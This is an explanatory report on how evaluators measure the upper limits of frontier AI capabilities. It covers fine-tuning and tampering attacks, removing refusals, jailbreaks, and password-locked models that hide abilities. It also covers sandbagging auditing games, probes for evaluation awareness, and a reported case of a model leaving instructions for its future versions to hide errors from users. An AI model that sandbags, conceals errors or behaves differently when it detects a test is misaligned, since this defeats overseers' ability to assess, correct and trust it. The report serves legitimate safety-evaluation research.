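Nobody can try every possible prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power of 100 strings of just 20 tokens, which is more than the number of particles in the known universe. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without extra assumptions. The rule of three doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker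 will look for prompts unlike the ones the evaluator used.

Refusals are the most obvious reason a low score may not show that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI then trained a private copy that didn't refuse and was better at biology. That copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The original zero measured refusal and didn't show how much the model knew.

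Safety filters cause a similar problem. They are usually separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, so someone testing the finished product can't tell whether the model could have answered a blocked question. A model can also fail a task because its token budget is too small. AISI found that some hacking tasks were solved only when the budget reached 50 million tokens.

Sandbagging is harder to spot because the model still answers, but badly. It need not involve scheming. Greenblatt and colleagues mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which an evaluator who never tried such an introduction would have missed. It would be more worrying if a developer trained its model to do badly on known tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or if a capable model recognised a test and underperformed on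 it.

### Strong enough for which attacker?

An evaluator only has to match the attackers who could plausibly get access to the model. The table shows what a fair test needs in three cases, using Charnock and colleagues' names for the levels of access.

| Who might misuse the model | What they can do | What a fair test needs | Depth of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user of the product | Write prompts, look for ways round refusals, split a harmful job into harmless-looking parts | A helpful-only version with the safety filters off | Black-box |
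| A customer who can fine-tune the model through the developer's interface | All of that, and train the model on their own data | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Grey-box |
| Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights | Any training, any change to the model's internals, with no filters | Extensive fine-tuning for the dangerous task, ideally with custom training methods | Grey-box to white-box |

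The first case matters most for closed models. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, can at best make the model answer as if it had no refusal training. Testing a version that never had that training therefore also covers jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 this way, to estimate the most an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting up harmful requests.

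This test works only if the helpful-only version is as capable as the original. With gpt-oss, OpenAI brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero while maintaining scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The evaluator still has to supply a good scaffold and a large token budget, but doesn't need to look inside the model or hold its weights.

Customers can do more with a model if they can fine-tune it through an interface. Che and colleagues cite a study in which ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune. A customer might also fine-tune a model to improve its performance on a particular task. If a developer sells fine-tuning, attackers can buy it too, so a test without it omits a method they could use.

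Someone who steals the model can train it however they like, so the evaluator has to train it too. The evaluator can do this through an interface or at the developer's offices, without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues add that auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and have the developer run the finished tests on the real one. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is both flexible enough for a thorough audit and secure. For the most demanding tests, it may be more practical to visit the developer, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

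An access agreement should list fine-tuning explicitly, because Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box access when evaluators use their own data, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box.

Having the weights may not be enough either. Fine-tuning a large model well takes code and settings that developers often spend weeks or months refining, and Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors use the developer's code and settings. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss used the training system behind its commercial reasoning models. An outside team with only the weights would probably draw out less of the model's ability and so report too low a limit on what it can do.

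Outside testers already lacked this kind of access when the Alignment Research Center, the organisation METR grew out of, tested GPT-4 before its release. According to OpenAI's account, which METR quotes, the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. OpenAI wrote that they would need both fine-tuning and the final version before anyone could reliably judge the risky abilities they were looking for.

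### Planting an ability to see whether testers find it

All this assumes that fine-tuning finds abilities that prompts miss. That is hard to check on ordinary models, because nobody knows which abilities the prompts have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities on purpose. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters (small even in 2024) to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to copy the answers of a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the strong performance without the password, using the score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

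Training on a single good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because one letter carries much less information than a page of working. Training on one type of mathematics problem also unlocked the others, and training on one subject could unlock abilities that the team had locked with a different password.

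Fine-tuning recovered less of the hidden ability when the examples were poor. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, produced scores above that model's own but often well below the hidden level, however many examples the team used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens any conclusion from such a test.

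The team also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to tell good answers from bad. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers and the team trained it on the best 64, repeating this cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It recovered much less in mathematics, because the model was imitating one so weak that it gave hardly any correct answers to reward.

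These failures matter most for frontier models. If a model's hidden ability exceeds what any human can demonstrate, the evaluator has no good examples to train it on. If the model also never shows the ability by chance, reinforcement learning has no successes to reward. The evaluator can then fine-tune for weeks and still get a low score from a capable model.

Skills hidden by a password lock may also be easier to recover than skills hidden by anything that arises naturally, because the team trained each model to be good at the task before hiding the skill. In a toy experiment with very small models, those locked from the beginning of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data as for those locked afterwards. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) continued this line of work in *The Elicitation Game*, which Charnock and colleagues cite as evidence that tests on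 a model's internals can find abilities that questioning it misses entirely.

An evaluator can check the planned elicitation by planting an ability in a copy of the model and seeing whether the elicitation finds it. Laboratories that test blood for a virus do the same when they also run a sample known to contain it. If the elicitation misses the planted ability, a low score on the real model is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

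### Prompts compared with fine-tuning

Che and colleagues studied capabilities hidden in a different way, by "unlearning", which is further training that developers sometimes use to try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They kept versions from eight points in each training run and added one model from earlier work, for 65 in all. They attacked every model in eleven ways. Five used only prompts. The other six, which they call tampering, involved changing the model's internal activity, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

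The table shows how the original model and the best version from four of the methods scored on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would earn about 25%.

| Unlearning method | Score before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
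| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked almost perfectly, but fine-tuning brought back nearly all the knowledge. The method in the last row resisted fine-tuning much better, but it made the model less useful for ordinary tasks, and the model often struggled to write fluent text.

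None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model a whole field, which suggests that it already had most of the knowledge. The attacks also needed very little computation. Tampering took less than the leading prompt attacks, so deeper access can make an evaluation stronger while reducing the computation it needs.

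Fine-tuning may also set a limit on what future prompts could achieve. Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of five prompt attacks on each model, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They then tested a private AISI prompt attack whose details most of the team didn't know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

These counts are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. All 65 models descend from the same small original, and many are snapshots of the same training run, so they are far from 65 independent tests. On five of them, a skilled team with a private method also got better performance by prompting than fine-tuning had predicted. Fine-tuning gives a more cautious estimate of what a model can do than prompting does, but some prompts may still do better.

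### A developer attacks its own model

Wallace and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of this kind on gpt-oss, which OpenAI was about to release. Once it was out, anyone could retrain it and OpenAI could never recall it, so the team first took the role of an attacker. They assumed this attacker had strong technical skills, a good training system, data on the dangerous subject and several million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

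The researchers used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology and hacking, giving it a web browser or a command line to use. They tested whether the resulting model would reach the level called "High" in OpenAI's safety rules. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model had stopped refusing and learned to use the browser better. On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data to target that weakness.

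The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, and its score on a separate professional-level set rose by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, the trained model, the original model and o3 all failed to complete anything without hints. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing moved the task forward in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained the model heavily to work as an agent, so more training aimed at hacking had little to add.

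The team tried other methods on the hacking tasks, such as having the model propose several next steps and choose among them. None added more than four percentage points. The team estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but it would be a serious handicap for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

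OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after such training. OpenAI then released the model.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons they may not have reached the model's true limit. Their training sets were fairly small and left out important skills, including finding unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had done better with elaborate ones. They did not restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though a determined attacker might. They also used o3 to write some of the practice material, and anyone attacking gpt-oss today could use a stronger model.

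The comparison with o3 is only partly reassuring, because a model at about o3's level may not have been far below OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, which it launched a month before gpt-oss, as High in biology.

The team also argued that the release would add little to what attackers already had, since another open-weight model scored about as well on most of the biology tests. This claim is easier to support than an absolute limit on what the model can do, because errors in the tests affect both models. But the team had not retrained the rival models, so it underestimated their worst-case capabilities. It also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could push open-weight models past the danger level without any single release appearing to be the cause.

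### What if the model is holding back?

For its test, OpenAI trained the model not to refuse. Sandbagging is harder to deal with, because the evaluator doesn't know whether the model is doing it. AISI, working with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up an exercise to find out how well testers could detect it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes the rules of its auditing game. A red team of three or four people prepared a set of models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and chose tasks that would make detection difficult. A blue team of similar size then investigated without knowing which models underperformed or how the red team had trained them. A referee enforced the limits on both teams and judged the blue team's report.

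For a clear win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every model that was sandbagging and at 50% or less for every honest one. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. These conditions reflect what a real decision would require, since a company is unlikely to delay a release over an evaluator's vague suspicion.

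In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the blue team tested ten methods, most of which it had developed before the game. One was to train a model on the task and see whether its score jumped. But training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so the method was prone to false positives. A jump might mean that the model had been hiding its ability, that the earlier test had been poor, or that the model had just learned something.

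The false accusations do less harm when an evaluator wants an upper limit on how dangerous a model could be, because the evaluator can use the higher score without deciding why the lower one was low. Similarly, the team's short-term advice to developers is to train the model on the same kind of task as the test, which should remove sandbagging if there is any. The team also called for more research to make sure that such training works.

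The training may have taught the model something new, and how much that matters depends on the attacker. Someone who stole the model could train it too, so the score after training is the right one for judging that threat. That score may be too high for a user who can only write prompts. It would still be a cautious upper limit, but it could lead a developer to restrict a model that was safe to offer through an ordinary interface.

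With white-box access, an auditor can also look for hidden abilities by examining the model's internal activity for signs of knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by changing its answers to suit their politics. An auditor could compare thousands of answers, find no difference, and still have missed the prompts that matter. But if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the answers can't depend on that claim.

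This is about as close as anyone gets to direct evidence that something is absent. The original difficulty remains, though, because when one classifier finds nothing, another might still have succeeded. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and still under development.

### How much access should an auditor ask for?

Cen and Alur, who treat black-box access as the minimum, worry instead that evidence about how a developer built a system may not show an auditor how it behaves. The same training data, training procedure, or design can produce many different models, depending on the settings and on chance. Only tests of the finished model avoid this problem, and black-box access is the least intrusive way to run them. They compare such testing to crash-testing a car without taking the engine apart.

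Their main example is a New York City law that requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools, comparing how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. Black-box access and suitable test data are enough to calculate these rates, because the audit measures what the tool does with applicants and doesn't depend on drawing out a hidden ability. Casper and colleagues would still want deeper access, because a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. But that concerns why the tool behaves as it does, which goes beyond the figures the law requires.

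One of Cen and Alur's arguments fails for claims about dangerous abilities. They argue that human recruiters could change their behaviour for an auditor, whereas black-box test results are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the system responds to the auditor as it would to everyone else. The password-locked models are a counterexample because they performed weakly unless the password appeared, so an auditor without it would have seen only the weak behaviour.

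Their view of an audit as a hypothesis test is still useful because it makes the auditor ask how likely the test is to find a dangerous ability that the model has. Black-box tests of unlearned models like those in Che and colleagues' study were often unlikely to find one. Fine-tuning raises the likelihood, and auditors can estimate it by testing models with planted abilities.

Charnock and colleagues suggest basing the level of access on how much the model has changed. They consider black-box access suitable for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result. This guide is sensible for a closed model but works less well when the developer plans to publish the weights, because attackers can then fine-tune even a minor update.

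Deeper access brings risks and extra work, so evaluators have reason to request only what their claim needs. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it, for example to plan a cyberattack. The token probabilities that make measurements more precise can also reveal how the developer built the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do, but setting these up takes staff time that a company may not have before a launch.

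### Where does elicitation stop?

Even with every kind of access, evaluators can always try another elicitation method, and it might improve the results even if the last three did not. They therefore stop when they run out of time or money, or when they judge that further effort would add little.

A practical response is to leave a safety margin. Che and colleagues borrow the idea from engineers, who design buildings to carry several times their expected load. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) likewise want companies to build margins into the thresholds at which they act, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

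Suppose a company decides that a model scoring 60% on some test would be dangerous, and estimates that the best attacker could get the model to score 15 points higher than its own evaluators could. It should then act when the evaluators reach 45%. The company has to be right that the gap is no more than 15 points, but it doesn't need to find the model's exact limit.

That number is hard to choose. In OpenAI's hacking tests, the extra methods added four points at most. In Che and colleagues' experiment, switching from the best prompt to the best tampering attack added 38 points for the model trained with representation rerouting. A margin based on the first result would have been far too small for the second. The difference makes sense because OpenAI had already worked hard to make gpt-oss a good agent, while the other team had deliberately suppressed what its models knew. A model whose low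 score comes from refusals, unlearning or filters therefore needs a much wider margin than one whose developer has already tried hard to raise its score.

Structural engineers can set safety margins with some confidence because they have tested many beams to failure. AI evaluators have little comparable data. They could start collecting it by retesting older models each year with the latest methods and recording how much the scores had risen since the original tests. This would also show how quickly a margin shrinks as methods improve.

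To check whether a margin is wide enough, an outsider also needs to know the threshold it is measured from, and few companies have published a definite one. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable definition. The scores reflect only what the companies have written down, so some may have stricter rules in private.

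The gpt-oss result shows what kind of upper limit can currently be set on a model's capabilities. OpenAI had the weights, the training system, the helpful-only version and as much time as it chose to take. Even with this access, it could conclude only that an attacker with a budget in the millions, using training methods and scaffolds like OpenAI's own in mid-2025, probably could not bring this model to the High level in biology or hacking. Each of those conditions could fail, and more access would not have removed any of them.

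## Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Because OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, anyone with enough computing power can repeat OpenAI's attack on the model, or try a stronger one, without asking the company. This makes open-weight models attractive to researchers who can't get deeper access to a closed model. How well an open model substitutes for a closed one depends on whether a researcher's claim is about an evaluation method, the open model itself, or a closed model.

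### What the weights allow

A researcher with the weights has white-box access to the model for as long as they like. They can train away its refusals to make their own helpful-only version, or train it on a dangerous task. They can also record its internal activity, change that activity and see how its answers change.

A downloaded open-weight model also stays the same throughout a study, whereas a company can update or withdraw a closed model partway through. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication requires continued access to the same version, even after a newer one has replaced it. Such access also makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

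Exact replication takes some care even with open weights. A second team needs the same prompts, settings and software, and preferably the same hardware, because a tiny rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it. A team that rents an open model from a hosting company should also check that the company hasn't compressed it.

Some developers release more than the finished model. The Olmo 3 family, for example, includes checkpoints from several stages of training, so researchers can find out when a behaviour first appears. But most open-weight releases leave out the training data and logs, so researchers can't settle claims about how a company trained the model from the weights alone.

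### How far behind are they?

Researchers can't use an open model to study an ability it doesn't have. Epoch AI measures how far open models trail the leading model with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This rule is generous to open models, because one counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would raise the lag to six months.

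Over the same period the average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI warned against extending these figures to other abilities and said they don't predict whether open models will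 match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Even for a single model, the estimate depends on the tests. AISI's short tasks put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind, but CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind on a broader mix of tests.

Several estimates have appeared since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a test of visual reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another combined index to find when a closed model had first reached each open model's score.

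| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Many abilities combined, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
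| Raschka, December 2026 | Another combined index | 3 months for the best open model, 6 for the best American one |

An open model's lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although the model hadn't changed and no better open model had appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter American controls on chips and closed labs' efforts to stop rivals training on their models' outputs could widen the gap to nine months. A researcher planning a year-long project should therefore not count on the lag staying at three or four months.

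### What it takes to run one

The largest open models are free to download but not to run. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, the French company Mistral has released the weights of its Large 4 model. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up about 1.05 terabytes. A server with eight GPUs of 141 gigabytes each has 1.128 terabytes of memory, which leaves only about 78 gigabytes for the text the model is processing and its intermediate calculations.

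Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Forkast (2026). At one byte each, the parameters would nearly fill the memory of 20 such GPUs, so in practice a team would need three servers.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. This saves computation but not much memory, because all the parameters have to stay loaded in case the next token uses different ones.

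A model with 8 billion parameters takes only 16 gigabytes at the more precise two bytes per parameter, so it fits easily on one GPU. Small models are somewhat less capable than larger ones, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier.

Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than running a model. With Adam, a common training method, each parameter typically takes 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for the gradient (which shows how to change it), four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages of past gradients.

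Adapter fine-tuning avoids most of this by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. In the most common version, LoRA, a table of weights W with d rows and k columns becomes

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Only B and A change during training. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the full table has about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together have about 131,000, or 0.8%. The gradients and running averages are needed only for that small share.

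The next table assumes the adapter has 1% as many parameters as the model. It leaves out working memory, which can be large when the model processes long texts.

| Task | 8 billion parameters | 1.05 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights | 16 GB (one GPU) | 1.05 TB (eight GPUs) |
| Train an adapter | About 17 GB (one GPU) | About 1.2 TB (nine GPUs) |
| Fine-tune fully | 128 GB (one GPU, barely) | 16.8 TB (120 GPUs) |

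If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, a week would cost about $500 on one GPU, $4,000 on eight and $60,000 on 120. Adapters cut computation by perhaps a third, less than they cut memory, because every training example still has to pass through the entire model. They also restrict how the weights can change, so a team looking for a model's upper limit might miss something that full fine-tuning would find.

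Researchers who only need a model's answers can pay a hosting company to run the model instead of using their own hardware. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6.

### Which findings carry over?

Findings about evaluation methods carry over fairly well because they depend on the method and on features that language models share. Examples include whether related questions make error bars too narrow and whether fine-tuning finds abilities that prompts miss. Such a finding is more trustworthy if it holds across several model families and sizes, on tasks that the models pass only some of the time. It also helps to know whether the effect weakens as models improve, as Qiu's result about question templates might. If a method needs only a model's answers, researchers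 can then test it on a closed model through the ordinary paid interface.

An upper bound on an open model doesn't need to generalize to other models, because researchers test the same model that attackers can download. This work has become more urgent as open models have become more dangerous. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outsiders can download the model and check the results.

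A finding about an open model is not enough to support a claim about a particular closed one, even if the two have similar scores. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks and kept pace with it through the first 11 steps of The Last Ones, a multi-step hacking test, but then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Equal scores on one hacking test don't guarantee equal scores on another, and they are even weaker evidence that two models will refuse or cheat similarly, because those behaviors depend heavily on how each company trains its models.

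Researchers who rely on open models can't study an ability that only frontier models have until an open model acquires it. In July 2026, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse than the newest closed models at hacking. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in a web browser's code, while American frontier models averaged 76.2%. CAISI also judged the previous month's leading open model, GLM-5.2, to be well behind the strongest closed American models at hacking, though it was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out.

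Open-weight models can match a closed model's abilities fairly soon. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 can build complete software exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview about five months earlier. Researchers could then study the ability in depth on a model they controlled, but their findings would come too late to inform the decision to release Mythos Preview.

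### Do models know when someone is testing them?

A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test, which would make the result a poor guide to its later behaviour. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness". Since 2025 they have studied it extensively on open-weight models, where they can examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers.

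The usual tool is a probe. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a simple one, which the team applied to 11 models. They started with 203 pairs of prompts, each pair consisting of one typical of a test and one typical of real use. At each layer of the network, they averaged the model's internal activity over the test examples and over the real-use examples, then subtracted one average from the other:

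v = (average for tests − average for real use) / length of that difference

Activity at a layer is a list of numbers, so v is a direction in the space of possible activity. The team scored each new prompt by how far the model's activity pointed along v. If prompts from tests and prompts from real use get consistently different scores, the model's activity contains information that separates the two.

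*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models distinguish evaluation from deployment better, with the improvement following a power law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six newer models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, all small enough to run on one 141-gigabyte GPU, and found this distinction in at least some layers of each model.

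Whether models act on this information is a separate question, because a model could hold it and still behave no differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues, from evidence on open models, against treating evaluation awareness as a single ability. A probe may also respond to something incidental, such as the multiple-choice format of many tests. Viliana Devbunova raised this possibility in a 2026 preprint, *Is evaluation awareness just format sensitivity?*

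Closed models also recognise tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites Anthropic's report that Claude 3 Opus, when asked to find information in a long text, remarked without prompting that it might be taking a test. It also cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who gave transcripts of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model could often identify them as tests and explain what they were for.

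These reports confirm that closed models also show evaluation awareness, but they rely on what Claude wrote, while most of the open-weight studies measured internal activity. A model may represent internally that it is being tested without mentioning it, so the two kinds of evidence don't show that Claude recognizes tests in the same way as open models. Checking that would require probing Claude's internal activity, which needs Anthropic's permission. Outsiders can still compare what closed models write in response to different tests, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides a benchmark for measuring evaluation awareness in frontier models.

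### Do weaker or altered models predict frontier behaviour?

Researchers disagree about how well the findings of these studies, and of others on small or deliberately altered models, apply to frontier models. The power law is one of the better arguments for extrapolating. If recognition improves smoothly with size across several model families, it would be surprising for the improvement to stop just beyond the largest model tested.

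But that model had 70 billion parameters, a fifteenth as many as Mistral Large 4, and a trend in how well models recognise tests doesn't show how they act on that recognition. A small model may recognise a test but be unable to plan around it. The internal signal also appears at different depths in models of different sizes, so a probe designed for a small model may target the wrong layers in a large one.

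Deliberately altered models, such as Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked ones, have a different advantage because the researcher knows the right answer. However, a planted behaviour may be easier to find or remove than one that develops naturally.

Failures on altered models are therefore more informative than successes. A detection method that misses a crude, planted behaviour will probably miss a subtle one in a stronger model. Catching the planted behaviour is easier, so evaluators need more evidence that a method works before using it to clear a frontier model.

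Outsiders can test part of this disagreement without a lab's help. Before the next very large open model comes out, they could use smaller ones to predict how well it will recognise tests, how deep in the network the signal of that recognition will appear, and whether suppressing the signal will change the model's behaviour. Running and probing the new model would take one to three rented servers. If the predictions failed, outsiders would have little reason to trust similar predictions about closed models. If they held, that would better support extrapolating from small models to large ones, though a closed model might still differ because of how its developer trained it.

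## Which questions need evidence from inside the company, and who is let in?

Usually, only the developer of a closed model knows how it was trained. Some evaluation questions are entirely about past events, such as whether training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, or whether the company's agents broke into someone else's servers. The answers are in the company's records. Testing the finished model can't replace those records, because many different histories could have produced the same behaviour.

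### Four questions about the company

A company may want to assure the public that its models don't secretly work against it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has divided this assurance into four claims that it will check at OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): training did not give models an incentive for subversion, strong tests don't bring it out, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Only the second can be checked mainly by testing a model, while the others lead to questions about the company.

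| Question | Where the answer is | Why testing the finished model falls short |
|---|---|---|
| What did training reward? | The model's attempts during training, the reward for each, and notes of any changes staff made along the way | Different rewards can produce models that behave alike in a test |
| When did a behaviour appear or disappear? | Checkpoints saved during training | The finished model is only the last of them |
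| What did agents do in internal use? | Full transcripts of their work, system logs and incident reports | The company may never have released the model those agents ran on |
| Would the company have noticed? | The monitoring system, its past alerts, and a list of the activity it covers | The monitor is separate from the model |

The training question matters because a scoring program may give full marks to a model that hides an error, and training will then make the model more likely to hide errors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's published finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. A tester who has only the released model might catch it hiding an error, but couldn't find out which part of the training had encouraged this.

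A clean test result can be just as hard to interpret. A developer that sees a model misbehave may train it until the misbehaviour stops. The model may then have lost the tendency or only learned not to show it where the developer looks, and it would pass the same tests either way. One of the main proposals in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is for outsiders to study a developer's internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. To do that, they need the earlier checkpoints and a record of what the developer did between them.

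Apollo Research (2026) warns that evaluation awareness makes the problem worse. Transcripts of ordinary internal work help because that work gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

Apollo Research argues for outside reviews of training, though it concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than a visitor could. It says that detecting scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, takes different skills from building a product. An outside group could develop those skills and use them at several companies, but only if, as Apollo admits, several developers let it in. The group could also look at material too sensitive to publish and report only its conclusion, which readers would have to trust without seeing the evidence.

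### What testers get before a release

Most outside testing of closed models happens shortly before launch and gives testers little of this evidence. OpenAI says it began giving outsiders early checkpoints with GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs among the groups that had tested its o3 model. The testers received early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates.

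OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR received the raw chain of thought, the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. METR could check for itself what the model could do, but it relied on OpenAI's written answers for what had happened inside the company.

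Time is often the tighter limit. Some outside groups get no access before release, some get less than a week, and a few get more than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. Evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model and fix faulty ones. But the company has to support them for longer and may have to delay a product that is otherwise ready.

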